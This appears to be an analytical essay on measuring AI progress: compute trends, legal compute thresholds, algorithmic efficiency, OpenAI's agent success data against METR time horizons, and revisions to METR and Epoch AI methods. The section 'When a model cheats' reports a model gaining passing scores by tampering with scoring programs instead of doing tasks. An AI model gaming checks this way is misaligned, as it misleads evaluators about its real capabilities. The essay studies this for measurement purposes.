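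OpenAI took advantage of this. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, says GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model and didn't have time to apply the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5.

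Counting experiments reverses the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. According to the title of a 2026 newsletter on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, final training runs account for a minority of this spending. A trend that counts only training compute would show a fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though OpenAI put more compute into improving its AI overall.

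Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and another 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The model could appear on a chart at 10^26 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on whether the definition of training compute includes reinforcement learning. On a trend growing fivefold a year, that difference equals 5.2 months of growth.

If every model had the same ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute, counting both would shift the trend line without changing its slope. But reinforcement learning has been growing from a very low base. Suppose pre-training grows fourfold a year for two years, from 10^26 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^27, while reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pre-training to an equal amount. The total then grows about 5.6-fold a year, compared with fourfold for pre-training alone. This faster growth would be temporary. Once reinforcement learning made up most of the total,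 it could keep growing at its earlier pace only if developers enlarged their whole training budget just as fast. Epoch AI expected this limit to arrive within about a year of September 2025.

It is harder to decide how to count the computation behind generated training data. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^25 FLOP, using text generated by a large model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP. Together, the two training runs took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 11 times the small model's own run and equal to about 18 months of the trend. Adding the large model's full training to every smaller model that learned from it would count the same computation repeatedly, but leaving it out makes the small model appear to need far less computation than it depended on. Epoch AI has raised this question and left it open.

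The GPT-5 case also showed that the models trained with the most compute aren't always the best performers. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth over that period would multiply compute by 56. Both figures can be correct, because the models that set compute records, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies. Epoch AI's frontier rule selects models by compute, so its trend describes how fast the biggest training runs are growing. Reading it as the growth in compute behind the best AI assumes that the models with the most compute are also the best.

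### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also had to decide which computation to count. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's recitals include computation from all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold, though it would be below it if only the main training run counted.

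The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the broad approach and describe the same two estimation methods that Epoch AI uses, one based on hardware and the other on the model's design. They also treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Epoch AI uses the same threshold for large-scale models and notes that it appears in some regulatory frameworks.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training could avoid the law's definition only if its later training used less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26.

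In the EU, a company whose model passes the compute threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, so the threshold determines who has to make that argument. This is a reasonable use of a convention if compute is roughly related to risk. The GPT-5 case suggests that the relation has weakened, since a newer and better model probably took less compute than an older one.

Outsiders also can't tell exactly which models are above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that it believed were. For any model near the threshold, even an estimate rated Confident could be too high or too low by a factor of three. Developers know their own figures, so this uncertainty mainly affects researchers, journalists and anyone trying to check compliance from outside.

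Epoch AI's selection rules also affect its forecasts of how many models these laws will cover. It projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but warns that its projections will increasingly undercount models as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. A regulator that used the projection to plan staffing could therefore hire too few people.

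### How much computation better algorithms save

Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, and some call the product effective compute. How fast efficiency improves depends on which result researchers hold fixed, and OpenAI got very different rates when it fixed different results. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's figures into yearly rates.

| Result held fixed | Saving in compute | Rate per year |
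|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at the level of ResNet-50, a standard model | 2 times every 17 months | 1.6 times |
| English–French translation at the level of an earlier system | 61 times in 3 years | 3.9 times |
| Go at the level of AlphaGo Zero | 8 times in 1 year | 8 times |
| The video game Dota 2 at the level of OpenAI Five | 5 times in 3 months | 625 times |

The last rate is arithmetically correct but useless for forecasting. OpenAI had repeated its own project three months later, using what it had learned the first time, and nobody expects it to keep finding fivefold savings every three months. Comparing closely related systems over a short period can give very high rates.

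Estimates for language models show the same pattern. A widely used estimate from Epoch AI's 2024 research puts efficiency gains at about 3 times a year. It compares models at the same accuracy in predicting standard collections of text, so it mostly measures improvements in pre-training. Much higher estimates, of 16 to 60 times a year, use a fixed band of benchmark scores among recent models and compare the first model to reach it with later ones that did so using less compute. These estimates measure how quickly other models match an earlier result.

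The two approaches would probably give different results even with perfect data, because benchmark scores reflect improvements in post-training, including the methods that let developers cut pre-training tenfold, and text prediction largely doesn't. The catch-up estimates also rest on few models, because developers of many leading systems don't publish their compute. In some bands, a single compute-heavy model such as xAI's Grok 3 can set the starting point and make all later models look efficient.

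A third difference is what counts as training. Any compute left out of the figure will appear as algorithmic progress. If the small model in the earlier example took 10^25 FLOP to train and matches an older model that took 10^26, it seems ten times as efficient. But if the total includes compute for the large model that wrote its training data, the small model took slightly more compute than the older one, so there is no saving. Some of the gap between 3 and 60 times a year may therefore come from compute that developers used on other models.

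The choice of efficiency estimate has a large effect on forecasts. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if efficiency improves threefold and 300-fold if it improves 60-fold. The 60-fold estimate is hard to justify for predicting the best models, because companies trying to pass the frontier have nothing comparable to the existing model that a company copying last year's result can learn from.

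### What disclosure could settle

Developers could resolve much of this by separately reporting the compute for each major model's pre-training, its reinforcement learning and other post-training, the generation of its data, and the experiments behind it. They could also name any other models that supplied training data. Researchers would then no longer have to guess at utilization, and could add up whichever parts suited their question. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures secret, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the figures to the authorities on request, though not to publish them. The authorities could release summary figures, such as the typical ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute each year, without revealing any one company's totals.

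Epoch AI could partly test how much these definitions matter with its public database, which includes notes on most of its estimates. Its 2024 tests of the frontier rule are a good model for the other tests. One chart could show growth since 2020 for the top models by compute, the best models by performance, and pre-training alone where Epoch AI can separate it. If the growth rates were similar, people could use the fivefold figure without worrying much about definitions. The comparison between compute records and state-of-the-art models after GPT-4 suggests they would differ, in which case forecasters would have to say which trend their prediction depends on and why.

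## Whether measured trends match AI use outside the tests

A measured trend that reflects a real change in AI should also appear in work that nobody designed as a test. In September 2026, OpenAI published detailed data on how often AI agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them. Google DeepMind later released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its model Gemini Argon.

Defenders of the trend lines can accept that models do worse on real jobs than on test tasks of the same length, as long as performance on both improves at about the same pace. Critics expect the pace to differ, because the test makers chose the kind of task that AI companies find easiest to train for.

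Some drop in success was predictable. Witkin quotes a list from METR's own paper of "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, and the agents never have to cooperate or compete with other agents. They also rarely have to economize on a limited resource or face serious consequences for a mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

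### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in their sessions with researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. The data came from a random 2% of conversations between January and July 2026, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

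OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could matter a lot, because those tasks are probably the open-ended ones that METR's suite also lacks. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes, and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if agents failed every uncertain task, to 62%, if they succeeded on all of them.

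In November 2026 OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration*. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method between the September and November reports, so they don't form one series. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas the November report describes agents completing tasks on their own.

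Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific jobs, so they overlap.

| Work given to agents | Success rate |
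|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The bottom row fits METR's list of differences. Code that serves a model to many users has to use expensive chips efficiently, and METR's tasks seldom test that. But agents did best at watching, explaining and reporting, so the table doesn't support a rule that they are good at code and bad at everything else. Those jobs may be easier, or people may accept a decent summary more readily than code that has to work inside a large system.

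### A gap of 33 times

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared the company data with METR's chart in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He calculated the time horizons the charts would predict using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The predictions were about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

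The prediction for OpenAI is close to what METR has since measured. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The rule of thumb therefore probably didn't create the gap.

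A better explanation for the 33-fold gap is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's coding jobs. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, dividing by that ratio cuts the gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. At four months per doubling, real work at OpenAI would then trail METR's chart by about 3 to 11 months.

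Naam anticipated this reply. He writes that METR knew an expert might be up to ten times as fast as its contractors, but that the gaps he reports are much larger than that. The reply also depends on whose time OpenAI estimated, and OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a capable outsider, OpenAI's unit is much like METR's, and the reply explains almost none of the gap.

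Jobs that fail for reasons unrelated to their length could also widen the gap. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible jobs, and faults in the agents' tools. He reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, a horizon at 80% success is very sensitive to such failures. In METR's formula, a model with α = 6 and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 54 minutes.

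| Jobs that fail whatever their length | Success needed on the other jobs | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 54 minutes |
| 10% | 89% | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 94% | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 100% | None |

The model is equally capable in every row. If one job in five is impossible, no AI system or person can have an 80% horizon.

The standard for success matters for the same reason. METR uses a program to check whether a result passes, but in real work a colleague also has to be willing to use that result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If that proportion held generally, a model that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work 40% of the time.

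These explanations help account for the size of the gap, but they support the critics as much as the defenders. If most of the gap comes from vague instructions, missing knowledge and work that passes its tests but isn't good enough to use, then an employer can't use METR's hours to decide how long a job to give an AI.

### Which jobs people hand over

The tasks in OpenAI's data are not a fixed set, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warned that its staff might have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. Defenders of the trend lines can argue that this change hides progress, because people delegate harder tasks once they trust the agents more.

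Suppose agents succeed on 40% of easy jobs and 5% of hard ones in March, and on 70% and 30% in October. If 80 of every 100 jobs are easy in March but only 40 are in October, the overall success rate rises from 33% to 46%. With the March mix of jobs, it would have reached 62%. The shift toward harder jobs would have hidden more than half of the improvement.

Delegation can also exaggerate progress, because people learn which jobs agents do well and hand them more of those. OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect this. Between January and August, researchers went from using agents mostly to write code to also using them for other work, notably technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of job with the highest success rates in November. If, for example, monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of jobs, and agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring jobs and 40% of the rest throughout,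 the overall success rate would rise from 44% to 52% without any improvement in the models.

The published figures can't show which effect was larger. OpenAI sorted tasks by length, which limits the second effect if most monitoring jobs are short. But this does little to remove the first effect, because researchers may hand over harder three-hour jobs than before.

### Whether the growth rates differ

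A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. Even a 100-fold gap would delay them by about 27 months, because it equals 6.6 doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that at 80% success, the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, because METR's success curve has only two parameters and can be drawn from two success rates. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the lengths of the two groups of tasks, which are the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, and produces one curve for March and one for October.

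| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80%, the calculation supports Naam. It also gives 16 minutes, although the exact match is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's figures and this calculation doesn't. At 50%, the level METR uses for its headline measure, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It would have grown almost fourfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and twofold at its original doubling time of seven months. So the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew more slowly than METR's current trend, but faster than the trend METR first published.

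The rates differ because October's curve is flatter. By this calculation, the agents became much better at long tasks but still failed short ones too often to reach 80%. The last row is the least certain because it extends a curve from tasks of two hours or more down to 15 minutes. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks would be a better guide.

METR's tasks show a similar difference between what models can do sometimes and what they can do reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, but reliably on only four. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the 50% trend, but this may not hold outside the tests if OpenAI's 80% horizon really has barely moved.

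Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of row. Going from 8.8 hours to 2,000 hours, the 80% horizon that Kokotajlo requires for an automated coder, takes 7.8 doublings. That would take 2.6 years at four months per doubling, and more than 12 years at 19 months.

However, Naam's evidence covers only June to October. METR's trend predicts about one doubling in that time, and small changes in the kinds of jobs people delegate could hide that doubling. In the earlier example, raising the share of impossible jobs from 10% to 15% cut the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 16, which would cancel most of a doubling. Researchers could easily have caused a change of that size by starting to give agents vaguer or more ambitious jobs.

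The ECI allows a comparison that doesn't use human time as its unit. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, or about 9.6 points in seven months. Under the index's formula, a 9.6-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 7.5 on ARC-AGI. On OpenAI's real tasks, the odds were multiplied by 2.9 for the shorter group and 3.6 for the longer one.

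AI success on researchers' jobs therefore rose about as much as it would have on an ordinary benchmark. This is an easy test for the ECI to pass because the range between the two benchmarks is wide, but the index would have failed if success on real work had hardly changed. The results on real work support the ECI's upward trend better than they support the hours on METR's chart.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

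METR has been trying to make its suite more like real work. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that most of the tasks behind the original measure took contractors eight hours or less, so it would have to build much longer ones. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds such tasks and covers publicly available models.

The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. Faisal reports that the length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is good evidence that the earlier trend didn't depend on the old suite's limited range of lengths. It is weaker evidence about real work, because METR estimated how long people would take on the longer tasks.

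The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

These ratings rank the models but don't measure the gaps between them, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above", or predict how long a model will take to go from borderline to good. METR could ask people how long they need to design an evaluation, but time would be a poor measure of difficulty if the hard part is having a good idea. Human time had already proved a poor measure for questions about videos.

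The usual explanation for the contrast is that companies rely on reinforcement learning, which works well where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If this explanation is right, METR's trend is real but applies to a particular kind of task, and extending it to the rest of research would require further evidence. In its report on Anthropic, METR similarly limited its estimate of doubled progress to well-specified tasks.

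OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit in their own work. Specialists in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Some pre-training specialists said they had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Researchers generally still thought they were better than the models at deciding which ideas deserved attention, but one doubted this would last long.

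Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, and said researchers needed to do much more work to fully understand the models' abilities. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. If he is right, trends will be hardest to establish for the work that matters most to forecasts of automated research.

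### What researchers spend and would give up

How much people use AI agents is another way to judge whether the agents have become more useful, and it doesn't require scoring tasks. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. By October, the top tenth of users were each using at least $23,000 worth a day. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

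This is strong evidence that researchers find the agents worth using, but weak evidence about how capable the agents are. Researchers presumably don't pay for them with their own money, and someone who starts 16 agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer spends a lot for a modest gain. OpenAI itself cautions that overall progress probably won't match such figures, because the parts of research that are hardest to automate take up more and more of people's effort.

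OpenAI asked staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they would find losing the agents and losing 40% of the team equally bad, 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

That is higher than the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in its study of programmers, much lower than the average of 4 in the April survey of Anthropic's staff, and close to Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2. But OpenAI's researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade, and they had already rearranged their work around the agents. A team that lost its agents for three months might struggle at first and then recover some of its old habits.

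### Data that would settle it

OpenAI could remove the effect of changes in what its researchers delegate by saving a sample of the jobs they delegated in one month, with the code and files as they were at the time, and giving the same jobs to each new model. Any rise in success would then come from the models. If the 80% horizon still grew much more slowly than METR's, Naam would be right about the pace. Researchers would have to judge whether they would use the results, since a classifier could miss the faults that lead a maintainer to reject working code.

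To help resolve the dispute over human time, researchers could time a few dozen OpenAI engineers on some of METR's tasks and on some of the jobs that they or their colleagues had delegated to agents. If the engineers finished METR's eight-hour tasks in an hour or so, most of the gap in level would come from the choice of whose time to count. If they took about eight hours, METR's tasks and OpenAI's jobs would be on much the same scale, and the gap would mean that agents do far worse on real work.

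Data from other companies would show whether OpenAI is unusual. Google has published data for only one period, so outsiders cannot calculate a growth rate from its chart. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data of the same quality, even though its models have set some of the longest time horizons. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and report such indicators. Shared rules about whose time to estimate and how to treat uncertain outcomes would make the figures far more useful, because a difference between two companies could now come from either their models or their methods.

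## Who revises the conventions, and for what reasons

METR and Epoch AI have both changed their measurement rules since 2024. Outsiders can judge each change by whether the organization published a reason, recalculated older results, and showed what results other choices would have given, and by whether anyone else could check or contest the decision.

### METR's new task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added some tasks and removed others, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's reason was that the old suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well, which is a good reason regardless of the new results.

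Progress looked faster on the new suite. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days instead of 109, which raised the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. Most of the difference came from the change in tasks. METR had argued for more long tasks, but that argument didn't determine which ones to add. METR's Alexander Barry considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in the results. He explains that the suite has only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence.

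METR made the change easy to examine by keeping the original series on display alongside the new one and publishing its analysis code and raw data. Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, and ErnestScribbler could all challenge METR's method because they had its data. METR also recalculated the horizons of earlier models, but apparently only as far back as GPT-4, so the trend before 2023 still seems to rest on the original suite.

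Only 34 of METR's 228 tasks have public statements and solutions, presumably because METR doesn't want developers to train on the rest. As a result, outsiders can dispute how METR turns results into time horizons much more easily than they can dispute the quality of its tasks.

### A mistake in the success curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. Its stated method finds the horizon and slope that make a model's observed results most likely, but the code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice called regularization, to keep a formula from fitting noise. But this penalty pulled every slope towards zero, which Barry considered "not well motivated".

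The penalty made each curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. If a strong model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its 50% horizon is about 9.3 hours. A curve that is 10% flatter but passes through the same point puts the horizon at about 10.3 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 30% of two-minute tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from about 51 seconds to 47.

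The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes in METR's January table to the 293 minutes that Lewis later used. If horizons double every four months, even a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. The effect on 80% horizons was larger for some early models.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, and the version with one slope for all models predicted unseen results best. Barry's figures imply that this version would put Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12, a larger cut than the correction made to any model's 50% horizon. After its May 2026 update, METR still described fitting a separate curve for each model.

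METR could defend keeping its method, because with a single slope the chart couldn't show whether some models are more reliable than others. Barry also cautions that he didn't spend long on each alternative, and that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's confidence intervals. Still, METR acted on an argument that its code departed from its stated method, but kept that method when another one predicted better. The 12-hour figure people quote depends partly on the method METR already had.

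METR's correction lowered the figures for the leading models, so its revisions have not all made AI look more capable. Barry reported that most of the alternatives he tried would lower those figures further.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR published three 50% time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing what the task asked.

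| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Lead over the lowest figure, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | None |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 11 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | More than 18 months |

The same attempts can produce different time horizons under different rules for cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds four times without cheating, fails twice without cheating and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

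The task suite's limits widen the gap. METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it could reach the figures of 71 and 270 hours only by extrapolating beyond its data. It had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it didn't consider the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

The numbers depend on what counts as doing a task, which is disputed. Someone who hands over a job wants it done, and a model that tampers with the scoring program hasn't done it. METR's unit is another reason to count cheating as failure, because its human times come from people who did the work. A person willing to tamper with the scorer might need ten minutes instead of ten hours, so crediting a model that cheated with a ten-hour task would compare its shortcut with someone else's honest work.

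The argument for excluding attempts in which a model cheated is that cheating doesn't show the model couldn't do the task honestly. METR uses its measurements to assess risk, and treating every shortcut as inability could lead it to underestimate a dangerous model. But if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those attempts removes mostly failures and overstates the model's time horizon. METR could test this by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

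The case for counting cheating as success is weaker, because finding a flaw in a scoring program is a different skill from the one the rest of the chart tracks. It can take skill to find such a flaw, and a security team might care about that skill more than about the original task, but the result belongs on a separate line of the chart.

This is close to Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. As long as models seldom cheated, "passed the scorer" and "did the work" described nearly the same attempts, so METR's choice between them hardly affected the trend. With GPT-5.6 Sol the two descriptions no longer match, and it is impossible to tell from the earlier data points which one the trend was about. METR gave all three figures, so readers could see that the result depended on the rule, and anyone who quotes only one figure is also choosing a rule.

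Outsiders are less able to check which attempts were cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review before deciding whether to change the score. To dispute those decisions, an outsider would need the record of each attempt and the task itself, which in most cases is private.

### Changes to Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's most visible revision, a change of scale, mattered least. Ho and colleagues had originally set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. That gave GPT-5 a score of about 2.7, whereas the published index gives it 150. They said they changed the scale to make it easier to interpret, and Epoch AI calls the new scale arbitrary. Because 20 points on the index equal 0.84 of the old units, their estimate of progress, 0.55 old units a year, is the same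 pace as about 13 points a year.

The statistical method and the list of benchmarks have also changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI says it uses this method because it handles uncertainty more naturally. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the least-squares method that Ho and colleagues used as the "previous" one, but Epoch AI still uses it to calculate its mathematics and software indices.

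According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks, up from 38 in the original study, including METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues had used those horizons as an outside check. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that both groups had measured, then tested it on the rest and found an R² of 0.85. Agreement between the two charts is now slightly weaker evidence because METR's results feed into the index, though one benchmark among 59 can't account for much of the agreement.

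A less visible change concerns models that can run at several settings, such as low or high reasoning effort. Ho and colleagues scored some settings separately, so their table lists "GPT-5-high" and a version of Claude Opus 4 with limited reasoning. Epoch AI now uses a model's highest score on each benchmark at any setting, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Its documentation gives this rule and its purpose, but not the date of the change or its effect on scores. Aigazine, a small news site, reported the change as a major update, but it put GPT-4 at around 110 to 120 when Epoch AI's own figure is about 126, so its details are unreliable.

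Using a model's best score across settings probably favours reasoning models slightly, because they tend to have several settings and older models usually had one. Suppose a model has four equally good settings, and chance moves each score by about 3 percentage points. The best of the four will be about 3 points above the model's typical score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that corresponds to about 1.2 index points in the middle of the range, or roughly a month of progress.

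Part of this is hidden because Epoch AI's scale has fixed points. GPT-5 always scores 150, so when its raw score rises, the gaps between older models shrink instead. Those gaps have shrunk, although the new benchmarks and method could also be responsible. The original study put GPT-4 about 5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, converted to the index's scale, and a 2026 Epoch AI table puts it 3.8 points below. This lowers the measured pace of progress between the two models, released 15 months apart, by about a quarter.

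A change like that matters most for claims about acceleration. Epoch AI has reported that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A lower early pace would make that ratio larger, even if later scores stayed the same. The uncertainty about GPT-4's score is much larger than the revision, since its 90% interval runs from about 121 to 130. But revisions in one direction can still change a trend's slope. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score whenever it adds data, and warns users that values may shift slightly. Between two successive editions, for example, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 146.76 to 147.06, or about eight days of progress. Readers who want the old values have to look in Epoch AI's earlier articles.

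Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath after finding errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original version and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest. The index now divides the old scores by the share of sound problems, so a model that scored 30% on the old Tier 4 counts as having scored 50%. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the results showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. Any gains by models that had already taken the old version came from changes to the problems. Epoch AI disclosed the errors, but FrontierMath is mostly private, so outsiders had little chance of finding them first.

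### The citation threshold

Epoch AI has changed the rules for its database of models with less explanation. In early 2024, a model could qualify as notable by having more than 1,000 citations, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets that threshold at more than 5,000.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, dated June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They cover changes including the order of the columns, the definition of confidence levels and the wording of the frontier rule, but not the new threshold. The 2024 guide listed only four grounds for notability. Epoch AI has since added training cost and the discretion of its staff, and the changelog has no entry for either. Epoch AI used to keep a more detailed history. The 2024 guide, for example, notes that the "Epistemic status" column was renamed "Confidence".

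The higher threshold could be justified, because machine learning papers now collect citations quickly and 1,000 citations may no longer single out the influential ones. But no reason was published, so nobody can dispute it. A higher threshold also tends to favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations.

The change in citation threshold probably doesn't affect Epoch AI's headline figure for training compute, because that figure covers the language models with the most compute, regardless of citations. It might affect the trend for notable models since 2010, though it isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower the growth rate. Epoch's database is public, unlike METR's tasks, so anyone can apply the old threshold of 1,000 citations and see whether the growth rate of 4.4 times a year changes.

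### Who pays, and who grants access

People often suspect these revisions because of who funds the work. Philanthropic donors fund METR, and AI developers give it free computing credits, though METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. The credits could still make it reluctant to offend the companies whose models it tests, and donors who worry about AI might like alarming results. No published evidence shows that either influence has changed a time horizon estimate. The March correction made the newest models look less capable, which would please neither developers seeking high scores nor donors seeking alarming results.

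Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' study, and two of its five authors worked there. Epoch AI says in its *Acknowledgements* that the index itself is an independent product over which it has full rights. It also thanks Lifland, whose forecasts now use the index, so the people who build these measures and those who extrapolate them know each other.

The study shows no obvious bias towards Google, and GPT-5 ranked first. The study's code is public and fits the model in a few seconds, so a sceptic can easily test the result. Readers can also catch ordinary mistakes. For example, Ho and colleagues write that their trend corresponds to a doubling of time horizons about every five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four months.

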